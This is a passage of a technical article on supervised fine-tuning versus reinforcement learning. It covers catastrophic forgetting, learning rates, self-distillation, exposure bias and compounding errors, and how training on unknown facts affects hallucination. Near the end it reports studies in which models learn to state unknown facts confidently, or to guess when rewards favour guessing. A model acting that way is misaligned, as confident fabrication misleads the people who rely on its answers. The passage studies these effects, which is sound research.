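SFT corresponds to forward KL and RL to reverse KL. Because forward KL favours broad coverage, SFT might be expected to preserve old behaviour better than RL. Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves on a number line. A large peak at −3, with 75% of the probability, represented existing knowledge, and a smaller one at 3.5 represented the new task. They trained a simulated model until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, then measured how much of the old peak it had lost.

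When the model had only one peak, it had to stretch or move that peak. Forward KL, which resembles SFT, did slightly better than reverse KL, losing 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak compared with 0.70.

The result reversed when the model began with one peak over the old knowledge and a spare peak at 0.5. Training with reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Training with forward KL took probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble this two-peak model, since they already contain many kinds of behaviour.

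The simulation gives a possible mechanism but is weak evidence that real models forget this way. Reverse KL ran at a learning rate of 0.01, but forward KL did not reach the new peak within 1,000 steps at that rate and needed 0.15. When the spare peak was further from the new task, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting.

The forward-KL training data also came only from the new peak, so the best fit to that data gives the old peak no weight. A language model can use the prompt to distinguish tasks, so it can increase the probability of answers for one task without taking probability from another.

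### Learning rate and batch size

Chen and colleagues tested whether the learning rate explained the forgetting by comparing rates of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT on a model's own initial answers. The lower rate caused less forgetting but never matched the higher rate's performance on the new task, even after ten epochs.

Joshi and colleagues reran four of the group's experiments, then changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update). Each cell below gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tests, in percentage points.

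| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

On MMLU, the original settings produced less learning and more forgetting. For the 1B model, the better settings were a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16 examples instead of 128. That learning rate lies between the two that Chen and colleagues had compared. GRPO still did better in three of the four rows, but SFT's extra forgetting shrank from at least 20 points to less than 4.

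The learning rate used in the original work is also slightly unclear. The appendix of *Retaining by Doing* gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger models, but Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the released training script. They reproduced the severe forgetting at that higher rate.

The two tool-use runs described earlier show how a developer could choose a damaged model without noticing. The run at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 64 beat the run at 1 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16 by one question out of 97, but it scored 40.1 instead of 69.9 on instruction following and 47.4 instead of 61.2 on programming.

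This criticism applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16, and they compared the best trade-offs rather than the runs with the highest new-task scores. But 1 × 10⁻⁵ was the lowest SFT rate they tried on language models. Lin and colleagues found that 1 × 10⁻⁶ preserved general abilities better when models learned medical calculations and product classification, usually with similar gains on the new task.

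The two groups report conflicting results on chemistry. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen models of every size they tested reached high accuracy only by forgetting a great deal. Joshi and colleagues used questions from the same collection, and their 7B model gained 34.6 points while losing only 1.4 elsewhere. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, because Joshi and colleagues tested a wider range of older abilities and may have used different demonstrations. They also did not repeat the training on DeepSeek-R1's mathematical solutions, which had produced the worst forgetting in *RL's Razor*.

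### Why large steps do more damage

Lower learning rates help preserve a model's other abilities even when it fits the training data equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at various rates. At any given training loss, the models that had taken larger steps scored lower on general tests, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the starting model.

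Within a single update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but each further increase in step size improved the loss by less. Several small steps can therefore reach the same loss as one large step with less internal change. Most of the difference appeared early in training, which fits Joshi and colleagues' observation that severe forgetting starts early.

Rofin and colleagues also connect the damage to pretraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which tends to leave the model at a point where the loss is more sharply curved, so the same fine-tuning step disturbs the model more. They use this to explain why a base model trained for longer can turn out worse after fine-tuning.

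The safe step size depends on the demonstrations too. Lin and colleagues derive a limit for a fixed tolerance of forgetting,

$$\lambda_{\max} \propto \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where λ is the step size, ε is the acceptable loss of general performance and s is the average number of tokens per example to which the model gives a low probability. With four times as many improbable tokens, the safe step is half as large. In their experiments, models that learned only product labels tolerated a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while those that also learned the reasoning behind the labels did best at 1 × 10⁻⁶. Foreign text and a high learning rate are therefore not competing explanations, since text that is more foreign to the model leaves less room for large steps.

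*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a difference in the same direction. After SFT on answers by Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B-IT showed forgetting on more tests than Qwen3-14B-Base, which the paper attributes to Gemma being a poorer match for the teacher. But unlike the Qwen student, Gemma had already been through instruction training, so it also had more learned behaviour to lose. After SFT, the Qwen student even scored higher than the RL models on graduate-level science questions.

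Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that low learning rates reduce forgetting but need substantially more training steps. They also found that a model with little spare capacity has to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new. Capacity is unlikely to explain all the forgetting, since Joshi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 14B model as in a 7B one. In their chemistry runs, training at a low rate fell short of two epochs at a higher rate, even with a third epoch.

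Below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned at least as much as those trained with larger batches, without forgetting more. Smaller batches mean more updates per epoch, which may be why they help at low learning rates.

One experiment contradicts the advice to use a low learning rate. When Ren and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B-Base to reason at length, one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ lowered its instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%. One epoch at 1 × 10⁻⁵ lowered it to 40.5%, and a second epoch raised it only to 41.6%. These runs probably ended during the temporary dip that the group found in its longer experiments. A low rate may protect a model's other abilities when it needs only a small adjustment, but prolong the disruption to them when it has to learn a very different way of answering.

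### SFT and self-distillation after equal tuning

Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which a copy of the model that can see the demonstration guides the model's own attempts. Both methods therefore learn from the same examples, but only self-distillation trains on the model's own text. The group tried many settings for each and chose those with the highest sum of new-task accuracy and average accuracy on nine kinds of older ability. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points, were:

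| New task | SFT: gained | Lost | Self-distillation: gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation and SFT are about equal on chemistry and tool use. Self-distillation does clearly better on the bar exam, and its advantage grows when the loss on older abilities is limited to 3 points. Under that limit, it gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. A 14B model also learned more of the bar exam material and forgot less with self-distillation than with SFT.

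Self-distillation also allowed a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe, and forgetting beyond that range was usually milder. But training on the model's own text does not guarantee that an ability survives. On the chemistry task, self-distillation reduced instruction following from 73.3% to 57.7%, while SFT reduced it only to 64.2%. Each self-distillation run also took about 1.9 times as much computation.

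The bar exam result may partly reflect memorisation, because many test questions are rewordings of training questions. For tool use, the group had to choose settings on the same 97 questions it used for the final scores. Neither problem obviously favours one method.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theoretical reason for self-distillation's advantage. They model reasoning as a path through a network of states, where most steps are routine and a few are essential. SFT changes the model's probabilities at every state along a demonstrated path, while self-distillation with a hint about the essential steps changes them only where those steps occur. The theory assumes that different tasks conflict only over routine steps, which self-distillation leaves unchanged, but real tasks may also conflict over essential ones.

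### The abilities that suffer most

In these experiments, the models mainly forgot how to do tasks that require writing. At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried on the 7B model, scores for instruction following, programming, mathematics and safe responses to harmful requests fell by about 20 to 49 points on average, depending on the task and method. Scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8 points.

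The pattern held at well-chosen settings too. After SFT on the bar exam, the model's MMLU score hardly changed (71.8% to 71.6%), but its competition mathematics score dropped from 72.3% to 52.9%. With self-distillation, the mathematics score dropped only to 70.0%. Instruction following fell by about 23 points with either method.

A model can pass a fixed-option test by giving the right option a higher probability than the others. When it writes an answer, it also has to stay coherent for hundreds of tokens, finish the task and use the required format. It may therefore keep most of its knowledge while becoming worse at using it. Because the two groups of tests also cover different subjects, Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms to check this.

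*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT raised one model's accuracy on mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0%. However, the model stopped following the formatting instructions in the same prompts, so a correct answer could still fail to meet the user's request. Across the paper's models, SFT lowered general abilities by an average of 33.2 points.

### The circuit study and what is left of the KL law

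*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examines how training changes Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's circuit for chemistry questions, meaning the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to its answers. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. About 52% of these were still in the circuit after SFT, compared with 68% after RL. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its KL divergence from the starting model was larger than the SFT model's.

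Two important differences between the experiments weaken this apparent counterexample to *RL's Razor*. The group started RL from the SFT model instead of the original one, so it compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. It also measured KL on prompts from the older tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' prediction concerns prompts from the new task. The group reports no KL figures and studies only one model.

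The study does show that a model's output probabilities on old tasks can change considerably without the model losing the ability to do them. The bound proved in *TMS* allows for this. The circuit evidence is harder to interpret. The heads were those that mattered for chemistry, the new task, so their survival is weak evidence of how the model handles older ones. RL also came after SFT, so it may have brought back into use some of the heads it appears to have preserved.

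The results from Chen and colleagues are a more serious problem for the law, because Chen and colleagues measured KL the same way Shenfeld and colleagues did, on the new task and with the starting model first. Across their smaller models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the smaller divergence led to more forgetting in four of the six. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MMLU, for example, SFT on its own initial answers produced a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while SFT on the 70B model's answers produced a KL of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9. Some of these differences are small, and each KL estimate comes from only 100 prompts.

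KL on the new task therefore distinguishes RL from SFT fairly reliably, but it poorly predicts which of two SFT datasets will do more harm. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no explanation for why a larger shift on one task would damage performance on others.

The learning-rate results are consistent with the law, since smaller steps may preserve abilities by keeping the model's outputs closer to where they began. Joshi and colleagues searched unsuccessfully for warning signs during training, but they did not check KL on the new task, which might have identified the damaging runs. Rerunning three of the nine older tests did work. Those three covered general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, and on tool use and the bar exam they led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

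## Errors that build up when the model continues its own text

Besides causing forgetting, SFT can leave a weakness in the trained task itself, because the model is trained on the demonstrator's text but later has to continue its own.

Suppose a demonstration works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. If the model would have written 350 instead of 340, the loss at that position is high, but the program still supplies 340 before the next prediction. When the model generates its own text, the 350 stays, and the model has to continue from "350 + 68". If the demonstrations contain only correct arithmetic, none of them shows what to do after a mistake. The most likely continuation is 418, which then enters the next line, and the text looks less and less like anything in the training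 set.

This mismatch is usually called exposure bias, and researchers were already trying to fix it in 2015. That year, Bengio and colleagues proposed mixing a model's own predictions into the text it trains on, and Ranzato and colleagues proposed using RL. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) write in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the RL approach aims to teach a model to correct its earlier mistakes instead of adding to them.

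### The quadratic bound

Even if the error rate stays constant, a long text is likely to contain an error. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of error at each token. Over 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Exposure bias makes the problem worse because one error makes further errors more likely.

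Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get for a learner that copies an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. Then the expected total costs satisfy

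$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

At each of T steps, the learner has a probability of about ε of leaving the expert's path. Once it has left, the demonstrations provide no guarantee about its behavior, so it may incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, for up to T steps.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows up to 10 extra mistakes. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be Tε = 0.1.

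The figure of 10 is a ceiling. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This comes to 4.7 for the same ε and T, about half the ceiling. It assumes that one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip happens to make them right again. It still grows with the square of the length as long as slips are rare.

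The assumptions fit language only loosely. Every departure from the expert counts towards ε, so writing "determine" where the demonstrator wrote "calculate" counts as much as a wrong sum, even though it does no harm. The worst case also assumes a learner that never recovers, but a model that notices the 350 and corrects it goes wrong for only a few tokens. So the bound shows that long outputs can go wrong even when training error is low, but not that they will.

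### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples in rounds:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

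In the arithmetic example, the demonstrator would see "350 + 68" and correct it. The modern version of this method is on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides text that the student writes.

DAgger reduces the extra cost to uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, and with u = 1 the earlier figures give a main term of 0.1. When a single mistake ruins the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The comparison of 10 with 0.1 also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, which may be harder to learn than the expert's.

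The two results differ because of coverage, meaning how often training includes the contexts that come up in use. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) proves a lemma about models that learn single skills and then have to chain them. Each kind of context has a ratio, which is the expected number of times the model meets it in T steps divided by its share of the training data. The total error is at most the largest of these ratios multiplied by the training error, ε. If contexts with an earlier mistake in them take up 10 steps of a 100-step task but only 0.1% of the training data, their ratio is 10/0.001 = 10,000, which is T², and with ε = 0.001 the limit is again 10. If every context had the same share of the training data as of the task, the ratio would be 100 and the limit 0.1. The paper also proves that no guarantee of this kind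 can be independent of length.

### The case that plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic growth of error with length comes largely from how the classical analysis measures training error. With the loss that SFT uses, error may not grow with length at all.

Their argument starts from the fact that this loss scores the response as a whole, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole responses and no factor for length enters. If the model is able to match the demonstrator exactly, the distance between their two distributions shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. (The distance is the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities.)

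They then consider the chance that model and demonstrator differ anywhere in a response. Until the first difference, both have written the same text, so this chance is the same whether one follows the demonstrator's text or the model's. Moving from training to use therefore costs nothing, whereas in the classical argument it cost a factor of T. For a demonstrator that always answers a prompt the same way, the loss in expected score satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

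$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{model}) \le \frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

J is now a score, so higher is better. The formula does not include T. R is the highest total score a response can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent.

Part of the gap between 10 and 0.1 comes from how the task is scored. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of any slip in a response is at most 0.1. If the task gives one score between 0 and 1 for the final answer, the expected loss is also at most 0.1, however badly the model continues after a slip. An expected loss of 10 is possible only when each of the 100 steps can add its own loss.

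Fine-tuned language models meet some of the conditions and probably miss others.

| Condition | Fine-tuned language models |
|---|---|
| Training uses log-loss | Met |
| The same parameters serve every step | Met |
| The total score does not grow with length | Met for one graded answer, but not for an agent that pays for each action |
| The model can represent the demonstrator | Doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one |
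| Training comes close to the lowest possible loss | Doubtful after short or gentle training |

The last condition is stricter than it looks because Foster and colleagues add up the shortfall over the whole response. If training stops with the loss 0.001 nats per token above the lowest the model could reach, a 1,000-token response has a shortfall of 1 nat, which makes the guarantee useless. The low learning rates that protect a model's other abilities may therefore leave the loss too high to meet this condition.

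Human writers and sampled models vary their answers to the same prompt. With such demonstrators, the guarantee improves more slowly as data is added, but it still doesn't depend on the answer's length if the whole answer receives a single grade. When each step is graded separately, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the expert during training cannot improve on this in general.

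In their experiments, the imitator's shortfall did not grow as the task lengthened from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow in the one language task, where a small GPT-2-style transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex network, and the demonstrator's weights did grow with length. That explanation reconciles the result with the theorem, but a developer's longer tasks are usually harder too, so the shortfall may still grow with length in practice.

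The same paper constructs a two-step task in which consulting the expert helps enormously. The expert's first move is very hard to copy, but a mistake there is easy to repair with the second move. A learner that can consult the expert about its own mistakes only has to learn the repair, while a learner limited to fixed demonstrations has to master the first move.

### Demonstrators beyond the model's reach

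*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the model cannot represent the demonstrator, for example when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student.

Some error is then unavoidable, but next-token training can add to it. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the demonstrator, but training produces a model whose squared distance is of the order of ε²T, where T is the number of tokens in the response. If the best possible squared distance is 0.0001, training on responses of 1,000 tokens could raise it to around 0.1. In the worst case, every objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem, including those used in methods like DAgger. A method that avoids it exists in theory but requires an impractical amount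 of computation.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in real fine-tuning. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds without a factor for length in a milder case, where the model falls short of the demonstrator but gives reasonable probability to everything the demonstrator writes. The risk is therefore greatest with demonstrations to which even the best-trained version of the model would assign very low probability.

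### Errors in the context of real models

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models err more after their own errors. The prompt contained a list of many five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got no more than about 95.5% of turns right.

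To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a longer context, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason in writing before they answer, stayed accurate even when every previous answer was wrong.

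This is good evidence that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, but it doesn't show that SFT causes the effect. Sinha and colleagues compared released models, all of which had also been pretrained. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, which may well include following a run of wrong answers with another. The thinking models differ in two ways. RL trained them to succeed at tasks, and their history leaves out their earlier reasoning, so they work out each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped models without thinking, so starting afresh probably explains part of the difference.

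*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison between paired models with the same base, data and training recipe. One model in each pair takes its own predicted states of a situation back in as input, and the other does not. The version without feedback was more accurate over long horizons, and further training did not close the gap. A made-up fact that the researchers planted in the state persisted under feedback but faded in a version that reasoned through the intermediate changes.

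In the running-total task, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in a single turn and got the right sum at least 80% of the time. If errors were independent and never corrected, this would require fewer than about one error per 9,700 steps. The result counts against Yann LeCun's 2023 argument that compounding errors doom language models that write one token after another.

Errors are probably not independent, though. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats a constant rate of independent errors as a useful starting assumption, but one that the evidence does not confirm. Failures cluster at particular stages, and coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail. The survey finds that runs tend either to go fine or to fail completely, which is roughly what one would expect if most errors are harmless and a few are unrecoverable.

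### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the argument about compounding errors assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well and goes wrong only when it generates text. If so, a program that checks the output and backtracks could correct the mistakes. But they designed a task in which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to predict the next token well.

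The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in the graph and names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The path is easy to find backwards, because only one path leads from the goal to the centre.

With teacher forcing, the demonstrator's second node is already in the context when the model predicts the third. Only one connection leads outward from that node, so the model can look it up without knowing where the goal is. The same is true for the rest of the arm, so the model learns nothing about planning from these tokens. Only the choice of arm requires looking ahead, and only one token trains the model to make that choice. When it generates its own path, the model picks an arm at random and follows it without error, even if it leads to the wrong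 end.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, all did no better than chance on the path-star task, even when the graph had only two arms of length five. Training the model to predict several tokens at once, without showing it the demonstrator's intermediate tokens, solved the task in some settings but not consistently.

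The failure occurs because the demonstrations contain the result of planning but leave out the planning itself. Foreign text and accumulating errors do not cause it, since the model's first choice is already a guess. If the demonstration first traced the path back from the goal, every step would be a lookup. Fluent human solutions may often have the same gap, because people tend to write down what they decided but not how they looked ahead.

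### Equal drift and unequal retention

If the problem is the contexts a model trains on, changing them should help even when the teacher stays the same. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, from May 2026, tested this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A deliberately harsh SFT run, with five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, made the model worse at everything tested. This damaged model then became the teacher. A fresh student wrote the beginnings of answers, the teacher continued them, and the student trained on the continuations.

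In the table, retention is the score after training divided by the score before it, averaged over MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Drift measures how much the wording of the model's answers changed from the starting model's.

| Training | GSM8K | Retention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 1.001 | 0.0096 |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0% | 0.826 | 0.0109 |
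| Student of the harsh SFT model | 46.6% | 0.952 | 0.0109 |
| Student of the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 0.981 | 0.0147 |
| RL | 47.2% | 0.990 | 0.0110 |

The student of the damaged model drifted about as far as its teacher (0.01092 against 0.01093), but it kept much more of its earlier ability and did better on all three tests. According to the paper, this is because some of the teacher's failures came from continuing text it had generated itself, and it could still give useful guidance on text the student generated.

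This evidence is thin for such a broad claim. The study used one very small model and one target dataset, and it measured drift only in words. The paper gives no learning rate or number of epochs for the on-policy runs, so the student may have had gentler training. The mild runs count against the claim, since ordinary SFT matched its own student on GSM8K and kept slightly more of the older abilities. Training the student on its own contexts was also not sufficient, because its GSM8K score fell to 4% when the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities instead of continuations.

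### Long outputs without recoveries

Exposure bias should matter little for short answers, because hardly any text follows a mistake. It is a serious concern in reasoning and agent tasks that run to thousands of tokens, especially if some actions cannot be undone.

The content of the demonstrations matters as well as their length. Developers often keep only solutions with correct answers, and a clean solution doesn't show the model how to recover from a mistake. Demonstrations that include a mistake and its correction give the model some practice, but the model may make different mistakes from the demonstrator's. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) addresses this by letting a small model attempt the task, having the teacher correct its first error, and training the small model on the result.

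Training a model on its own attempts does not guarantee that it can recover from every error. Uemura and Suzuki represent reasoning as a path through a network. They prove that, in this setting, self-distillation can succeed from the usual starting point and still leave the model unable to finish from some intermediate states when pretraining covered too few routes.

Errors are most likely to build up in a small model trained on a much stronger model's long solutions, because it copies them imperfectly and has many steps in which to make a mistake. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues saw an early drop in Qwen's scores on two competitions, when its answers became longer than the expert's. A model that could start such reasoning but couldn't recover from its mistakes would behave this way, though longer answers alone don't prove that errors were building up.

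## Examples that state facts the model does not know

Training on one-word answers can teach a model to make things up, even though such short answers leave little room for errors to accumulate. If a demonstrator states a fact that the model doesn't know, training raises the probability of that answer anyway. The model may learn the fact, or it may learn to answer questions of that kind whether or not it knows the answer. Researchers call the resulting plausible but false statements hallucinations.

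OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, that demonstrations containing facts a model doesn't know teach it to hallucinate. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns those facts into answers. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, a demonstration that gives the genre teaches the model to report what it knows. If the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, the film about Han Solo, a demonstration that names the film teaches the model to answer without knowing. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more for this reason.

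Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and adds the reverse case. If a GPT model declines to answer a question, a student model trained on its responses may learn to decline too, even when the student knows the answer.

Leo Gao had already described both problems in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). Suppose what a demonstrator writes, x, depends on a piece of information, h, that the model lacks. The best the model can do is to match the overall distribution of x:

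$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution amounts to guessing a value for h, then writing as confidently as someone who had observed it.

The argument depends on what the model learns from an unfamiliar answer. Goldberg accepts that a model might just memorise the question and its answer, which would do no harm. A reader goes further in a comment under the post, objecting that fine-tuning usually updates all of a model's parameters, so it can add the missing fact to the graph.

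### Lyon and an unknown village

Suppose a model is asked what country a place is in, and each answer is a single token. For Lyon, it gives "France" a probability of 0.90 and "I don't know" 0.05. For a small village it has never read about, it gives "I don't know" 0.60 and each of ten countries 0.04. The village is in Norway, and the demonstrator answers "Norway".

The loss on "France" is −ln 0.90 = 0.11, and the loss on "Norway" is −ln 0.04 = 3.22. Training therefore pushes "Norway" up much harder than "France" (0.96 compared with 0.10). On the village question, training pushes "I don't know" down hardest because it is the most probable alternative.

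The model can reduce its loss on the village by memorising that it is in Norway, which brings the loss close to zero and need not change its answers about other villages. It can also reduce the loss to 2.30 without learning any geography, if it stops saying "I don't know" about unfamiliar places and gives each of the ten countries a probability of 0.10. When asked about another unfamiliar village in one of those countries, it would then name the wrong country 90% of the time, up from 36%.

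Now suppose the demonstrator has never heard of Lyon and writes "I don't know". The loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00, and training pushes down "France", the correct answer, more than any other. If the model generalises from this, it will withhold other facts it knows.

### Sorting facts into known and unknown

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, built from the public database Wikidata.

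To find out which answers the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | 24% |
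| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never correct, but some samples correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No correct answer | 36% |

The group then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to its accuracy.

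The harm came with longer training. After 50 epochs the model had learned every example, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen, especially where the dataset contained many unknown facts. A linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here k is the share of the dataset that consists of known facts the model has learned, u is the same share for unknown facts, and accuracy is in percentage points. If half the dataset is unknown facts, learning them all should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4.2 points. With such a dataset, measured accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

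These averages include many questions the model could never answer, so they don't show how much accuracy it lost on the facts it knew best. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known questions dropped from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 epochs. When it contained only highly known facts, accuracy on those questions hardly changed (98.7% to 98.4%).

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for a model trained on the original answers. The new labels prevented many wrong answers but also reduced correct answers by about seven percentage points, which is the withholding Goldberg warned about.

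Training on "maybe known" facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on the best-known facts, because the model got better at recalling facts it was unsure of.

### How the labels determine the guess

If models learn a habit from unfamiliar examples, changing the answers in those examples should change how they answer unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that a model reduces its loss on unfamiliar examples by learning a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that fits those examples as a group. In the village example, the blind guess gives each country a probability of 0.10.

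The researchers first trained two copies of the model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first copy's dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second copy's dataset, they were always B or C. Both copies chose the correct letter more often on familiar questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second copy's approached half B and half C.

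They then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, increasingly gave that answer instead. A third model was trained on "I don't know" equally often, but for randomly chosen questions, and its tendency to abstain did not depend on what it knew.

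These results support Schulman's account of the habit but weaken Goldberg's conclusion that only RL can teach a model to answer truthfully. SFT taught the model to abstain when the labels matched the model's knowledge, and RL taught it to guess when the rewards favoured guessing. The model guessed when a correct answer earned 2 and a wrong answer or an abstention earned −3. When abstaining earned 0 instead, it learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. With that change, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above 0.6.

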